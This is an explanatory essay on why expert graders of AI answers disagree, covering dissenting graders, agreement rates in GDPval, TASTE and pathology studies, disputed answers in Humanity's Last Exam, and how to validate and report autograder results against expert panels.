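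The study's rule for human review is useful whichever side was right. A person reviews an exam if Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one mark out of 20, or if Gemini is more than two marks from the midpoint between them. In spring 2026, the rule flagged one of 37 exams. Testers could apply a similar rule to a strict human grader. If Ben is usually two marks below his colleagues, an answer on which he is five below or one above is worth rechecking.

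People may respond to deliberation differently than the models do. They may defer to senior colleagues or defend a mark to save face. The models graded each exam afresh, so Gemini was lenient again each time, but people remember earlier discussions, and Ben might become less strict after a few of them. That would reduce the disagreement, but his later marks would no longer be independent of his colleagues'.

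### The dissenter who saw the error

Suppose three doctors grade 60 AI answers about treating a cold at home. Six of the answers tell an adult to take two 500 mg paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets every six hours, plus a cold-and-flu sachet at bedtime. The tablets alone reach the usual daily maximum of 4 grams, and many sachets also contain paracetamol, so taking both can exceed that limit even though each piece of advice sounds ordinary. One doctor, Eva, notices this and fails all six answers. The other two doctors pass them, and all three agree on the remaining 54.

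Eva agrees with her colleagues 90% of the time, while they agree with each other on every answer. If testers dropped her, pairwise agreement would rise from 93% to 100%, but six answers that could lead to an overdose would count as good. Raising her marks to correct for strictness would also be a mistake, because she is no stricter than her colleagues on anything else.

A lone dissenter is probably wrong about an easy answer. If three graders each independently make a mistake on 10% of answers, the dissenter will be right in only 10% of the two-against-one splits. But if an answer contains an error that each grader has only a 30% chance of noticing, the dissenter will be right in 70% of the splits, because it is more common for only one grader to notice the error than for two. The majority is therefore least reliable on answers with well-hidden errors, which are the answers testers most need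 experts to grade.

Removing people for disagreeing also changes how the others grade. If Eva knows her job or a bonus depends on matching her colleagues, and she expects them to miss the overdose, she has an incentive to pass the answer. Agreement would rise as graders learned to predict each other's marks, even if they read the answers less carefully.

Testers can instead show the other two doctors the disputed sentence and Eva's reason, without her name, and ask whether their marks should stand. If they still disagree, a pharmacist who hasn't seen any of the marks can check the total dose. Testers can also record how often each grader's lone dissents turn out to be right. They should replace a grader who still misses planted errors after retraining, contradicts earlier marks on hidden repeats or gives reasons that the answers don't support. They shouldn't replace a grader just for being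 outvoted, however often that happens.

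## What expert grading cannot settle on complex questions

A pharmacist can settle the dispute over the cold remedy by adding up the paracetamol. Complex questions often have no such quick check. Better guidance and retraining graders will still remove some disagreement, but competent experts who interpret the guidance the same way may still give different marks, or may agree on a wrong mark.

### Why complexity makes grading harder

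Long answers give graders more chances to make mistakes. Suppose an AI system describes a laboratory method in 20 steps, and an expert judges each step correctly 98% of the time. The expert will misjudge at least one step in about a third of such answers, and if a single bad step ruins the method, one misjudgment can decide the grade. Many tasks are longer. Those in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, take an experienced person seven hours on average, and some include up to 17 reference files.

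Complex tasks also tend to have several good solutions with different strengths. Patwardhan and colleagues note that GDPval's graders often considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert who cares most about presentation could therefore rank the two systems in the opposite order from one who cares most about accuracy, even if neither expert overlooked anything.

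Sometimes no single expert can judge the whole answer. Advice on treating epilepsy during pregnancy, for example, draws on both neurology and obstetrics. If a neurologist and an obstetrician each grade all of it, each is partly guessing about the other's field, and their disagreement may only reflect those guesses. Testers can have each specialist grade their own part, but someone still has to check how the parts fit together, because a drug that controls the seizures well may harm the baby.

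Other errors take hours to find. If a mistake in a calculation takes two hours to trace and each grader has ten minutes, the graders will probably all miss it and agree that the answer is good. Some answers can't be judged by reading at all. Two chemists may disagree about whether a new synthesis will work, and neither can know until someone tries it.

### How often experts agree

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them chose a tie. By this measure, people who guessed would agree about 50% of the time if they never chose a tie, and 56% if they chose wins, ties and losses equally often.

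*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a higher figure for research judgment. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by a language model, then tested whether AI systems could predict the researchers' preferences. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the test's labels 77% of the time. But the test contains only 92 pairs of proposals, which they chose because the preference was clear. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in the preference after discussing them with a colleague. The 77% comes from comparing that preference with scores from researchers outside the discussion. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

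Before discussion or selection, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% afterwards. Baig and colleagues found clear agreement, at 68%, only when a researcher was strongly confident in a preference, which was the case in 65 of the 353 comparisons. So 77% is a fair benchmark for an AI system on those 92 pairs, but it is weak evidence of how well experts agree on proposals in general. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, which a commenter on *TASTE* thought was too little, and they might have agreed more with more time.

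*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared pathologists' diagnoses with those of an expert panel. The diagnoses matched 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells that are not cancer. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson, Frederick and colleagues, 2017), pathologists read the same slides again months later. For atypia, they repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Much of the disagreement over borderline biopsies may therefore come from individual pathologists being inconsistent, rather than from groups of pathologists holding different views.

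| Judgment | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| Professional work in GDPval | Two experts, with half credit for some near misses | 71% |
| AI safety proposals, 92 selected pairs | One confident researcher and scores from others | 77% (estimate) |
| AI safety proposals, before discussion or selection | Researchers' first preferences | 53% |
| Breast biopsies | One pathologist and an expert panel | 75.3% |
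| Borderline breast biopsies | One pathologist and an expert panel | 48% |
| Borderline breast biopsies, read twice | A pathologist and the same pathologist's earlier reading | 53% |

The percentages don't rank these fields by how objective they are, because the level of agreement expected by chance differs. With two proposals to choose from, 53% is close to what guessing would give, but pathologists had four categories, so 48% is well above what even guessing would give. HealthBench's physicians agreed on about 78% of marks, when chance alone would have produced 65%.

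A subject's reputation for being subjective is also a poor guide to how well experts will agree. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts who judged political neutrality reached an alpha of .79 on one set of examples and .72 on another. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), three experts reached an alpha of .53 when judging whether a claim was stated, a task that seems to require only reading.

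### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam turned out to be disputed, even though the test was meant to avoid such problems. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 2,500 very difficult academic questions and excluded open-ended ones. The version in the journal Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

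*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes. A question could go forward only if leading AI systems failed it, which happened in about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions, but they didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

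Selecting questions that AI systems fail also favors questions with wrong official answers, because a system that answers those correctly is counted as failing. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers, and AI systems fail all of those but only 15% of the rest. About 19% of the questions will then pass the filter, close to the actual share, and 26% of those that pass will have wrong official answers. Reviewers with five minutes for each question could easily miss many of these errors.

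FutureHouse, which develops AI tools for scientific research, used human experts and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it concluded that the answers to about 29% of them were incorrect or misleading, based on the published literature. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that laboratories have made only a few atoms of. FutureHouse objected that oganesson may be a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published tables don't count it as terrestrial matter.

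Phan and colleagues found lower rates in their own checks. Reviewers examined a sample of 300 questions, question writers could reply to objections, and the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults. A second sample of 300 gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public test. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave a rate of about 18%, which would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

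The number of reviewers and the rule for combining their votes can greatly change such a figure. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound questions. At least one will object to 27% of them, but a majority will object to only 3%. Now suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting a wrong answer. At least one will spot it 78% of the time, but a majority only 35% of the time. Flagging a question whenever any reviewer objects rejects many sound questions, while following the majority misses many wrong answers. Phan and colleagues report that in several cases one reviewer knew of something crucial that the others didn't, such as a decades-old paper.

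The 29% and the 18% also measure different things. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published evidence, but an answer based on a contributor's unpublished experiments can conflict with the literature and still be right. Phan and colleagues counted disagreement that remained after the question's author had replied, but reviewers may give in to a confident author who is wrong. Neither figure is therefore a pure error rate, though even the lower one means experts dispute about one in six official answers in these subjects.

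The most thorough check so far is by researchers at Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts review all 2,500 questions with help from AI systems:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% includes revisions that only fixed formatting or the explanation accompanying an answer, so it is not the share of wrong answers. Changes in AI systems' scores better indicate how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the questions whose wording or official answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole text-only test. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the test. Most other systems' results imply nearly the same share.

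Higher scores don't prove that the new answers are right. AI systems helped screen the questions and suggest repairs, so some revised answers may favour the answers such systems tend to give. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to human experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### When disagreement is information

Some researchers argue that testers shouldn't always try to eliminate disagreement. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the ideas that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is a sign of poor work. They argue that forcing people to agree through more detailed instructions hides which items are ambiguous. CrowdTruth, the method that scores graders, answers and criteria together, grew out of this idea. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" can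 imply that only one view is right. She also urges researchers to publish each person's labels instead of a single combined one.

This makes sense for many expert judgments. If 70% of doctors would accept a treatment plan and 30% would not, a patient who asks for a second opinion has a good chance of hearing a different one. A patient told only that the plan is "acceptable" would not know that. In TASTE, too, some researchers still disagreed about how well a technique would work after discussing it.

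Factual questions have right answers, regardless of how graders vote. If two of three doctors overlook an overdose in medical advice, the advice is still unsafe. The split shows that the error is hard to notice, but the patient still needs to know the correct dose. The two marks aren't equally valid perspectives, because the doctors who missed the overdose made a mistake.

If a measurement, a document or a proof would settle a dispute between experts, they disagree about a fact, and testers should look for that evidence or call the answer undecided. If the experts would still differ given the same evidence, because they weigh cost, risk or clarity differently, the spread of their opinions is the result. A complex answer often raises both kinds of dispute, so the guidance should have separate criteria for facts and for judgments of quality.

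Zhai and colleagues' data show that disputes can often be settled in some subjects. Among the mathematics questions that failed their first check, they classified 37% of the official answers as wrong and only about 4% as uncertain. Biology and medicine were similar. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they classified about two thirds to three quarters as uncertain. Physics questions surely have right answers, so "uncertain" there may often mean that the reviewers lacked the time, evidence or specialist knowledge to find them.

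An unstated assumption can also make a factual question look like a matter of opinion. One exam question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another decides which parts to accept. Respondents had to say what share of the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, because the two steps run slightly different calculations on a real computer. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics of the method. Both answers are reasonable, and the question would have a single correct answer if it specified theory or real hardware.

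### What expert marks can show about an autograder

Testers usually check an autograder against expert marks, so disagreement between experts limits what the check can show. GDPval's autograder agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures don't show that the autograder is nearly as good as an expert, or that 71% is the highest agreement it could reach.

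Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert is independently right with probability $a$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.71,$$

which gives $a=0.82$. An autograder that never made a mistake would then agree with an individual expert 82% of the time. One that agreed 66% of the time would be right on about 75% of comparisons, seven or eight points less often than an expert. Real experts share some errors and differ in taste, so these are not estimates of GDPval's true accuracy. They do show that a perfect autograder could appear to be wrong on nearly a fifth of comparisons.

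An autograder can also agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, the average kappa between an autograder and an expert was .59 for one autograder and .55 for another, compared with .48 between two experts. The researchers call this "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". Both autograders also passed a test of whether they could stand in for an expert, but the researchers point out that the test is easier to pass when the experts disagree more. The experts' own alpha fell short of the minimums the researchers had set in advance as a requirement for calling an autograder adequate.

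Comparisons with an average can flatter an autograder in another way. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores had a correlation of .56. The three best autograders had correlations of .51 to .59 with the average of the two experts, and the researchers concluded that autograders were a reasonable substitute for experts. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so it is easier to match. If a third expert resembled the other two as much as they resemble each other, the correlation between that expert's scores and the average would be

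$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{(1+0.56)/2}}=0.63.$$

The autograders therefore did somewhat worse than another expert probably would have, although the difference is uncertain with only 50 proposals.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) makes a more even comparison by measuring both people and autograders against the combined scores of a human panel. The researchers had four autograders score 70 research proposals, then compared each autograder's agreement with the panel to that of individual reviewers. The comparison is fair as long as a reviewer's own scores don't count towards the panel's.

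Having several experts grade each answer would raise the 82% limit, whereas grading more answers in the same way only makes these figures more precise. If five experts who are each right 82% of the time voted independently, their majority would be right about 96% of the time, so a perfect autograder would agree with it about 96% of the time. Five reviews would cost $430 per comparison at GDPval's estimated $86 per review. To find errors that most of the experts share, testers would still need planted errors or answers they can verify.

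### What to report

A majority mark does not show how divided the experts were. If 60% of a profession would pass an answer, a panel of three will pass it by majority vote 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. Adding graders makes the verdict more predictable, but a reader who sees only "pass" still cannot tell that two in five experts would fail the answer.

Testers should therefore publish how many graders gave each mark. Suppose three experts mark 200 answers:

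| Experts who passed the answer | Answers |
|---|---:|
| All three | 110 |
| Two | 30 |
| One | 20 |
| None | 40 |

By majority vote of the three experts, 70% of the AI system's answers pass. If all three have to approve, 55% pass, and if one is enough, 80% pass. Someone choosing a system for medical advice may care most about the 55%, while someone looking for ideas to investigate may be content with the 80%. If two systems have majority scores of 70% and 72% but the experts disagree on a quarter of the answers, the two-point difference deserves little weight.

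The report should also give the number of answers that experts felt unable to mark, because agreement rates leave those answers out. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse biological images, the expert skipped 15% of the 1,273 items and the autograder skipped 20%. They agreed on 87% of the items that both marked, but both marked only 72% of the total. Forcing the expert to mark every item would have made the results more complete, but some of the marks would have been guesses.

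The same study shows the need to report each kind of error separately. The autograder passed 27% of the items that the expert failed, but failed only 7% of those that the expert passed. On the 221 most critical items, the two agreed 97% of the time, but an autograder that passed everything would have agreed with the expert 96% of the time, because the expert failed only eight of those items. The autograder caught four of the eight.

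Readers also need to know how the testers obtained the marks. For a complex question, the most important details are:

- how many experts marked each answer, and in which specialties
- how long they had, and whether they could look things up or run calculations
- whether the testers selected the answers, as in TASTE, or drew them at random
- how well the experts agreed before discussion, and how often they agreed with their own earlier marks
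- which disputes the testers settled, on what evidence, and which remain open

The phrase "checked by experts" leaves out how much time the experts had, which is hard to guess because it varies widely. Reviewers had about five minutes for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, about ten for a proposal in TASTE, and nearly two hours for a first review in GDPval.

### Evidence other than expert opinion

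When a dispute is about a fact, published evidence may settle it. In its review, FutureHouse found problems that graduate-level reviewers had missed, mainly because it spent more time on the questions. But the literature can be wrong or out of date, or may not address the question. An automatic search like the one Farrow and colleagues tried may also raise many false alarms, so someone who knows the subject still has to read the sources.

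Careful checking takes so long that testers have to choose which questions to check. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, researchers used 21 AI models' answers to 380 multiple-choice questions to decide which ones to send to experts. They chose the 20 questions that the fewest models had got right and 20 that every model had got right. When nearly every model's answer differs from the official one, the question may just be hard, but it may also be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. After the audit, the researchers withheld 21 questions from scoring, two for removal and 19 for revision. The experts came from the groups that had written the questions, so outsiders might have found more faults.

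The most direct way to check a disputed laboratory method is to try it. One failure is weak evidence against the method, because a technician may have made a mistake. Even three failures in a row are not conclusive, because a method that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. The laboratory should also run a method known to work. If that fails too, the problem is probably with the laboratory.

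Trying every answer in a laboratory is too expensive, but trying a few can test the experts' judgment. Suppose a laboratory tries ten methods that experts rated feasible and ten that they rejected, and eight of the feasible-rated methods work but two of the rejected ones do. If the ratings were unrelated to whether a method works, a result at least this favourable to the experts would occur about 1% of the time. Testers could then put more trust in the experts' marks for similar methods. Some instructions, such as those for making a pathogen, are too dangerous to try. The best available substitute is to try a harmless task with similar steps.

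Testers can avoid the wait by asking about experiments that somebody has already run. *SciPredict* contains 405 questions on the outcomes of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Testers check each prediction against the real result, so nobody has to rate how plausible it sounds. This works only if the AI system hasn't already seen the result.

Research judgment can also be tested by its results. *TasteVal* (2026) had experts design experiments and measured how well they did, instead of asking people which proposals looked promising. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant. The best human result on each task became the standard for AI systems. This approach needs a result that can be measured within the budget.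 A proposal on how to reduce risks from AI systems that don't exist yet may not have one, which is why TASTE relies on opinion.

Mathematics has the most complete alternative to expert grading, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI system, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, one such language, and would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People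 still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short enough for experts to read in full.
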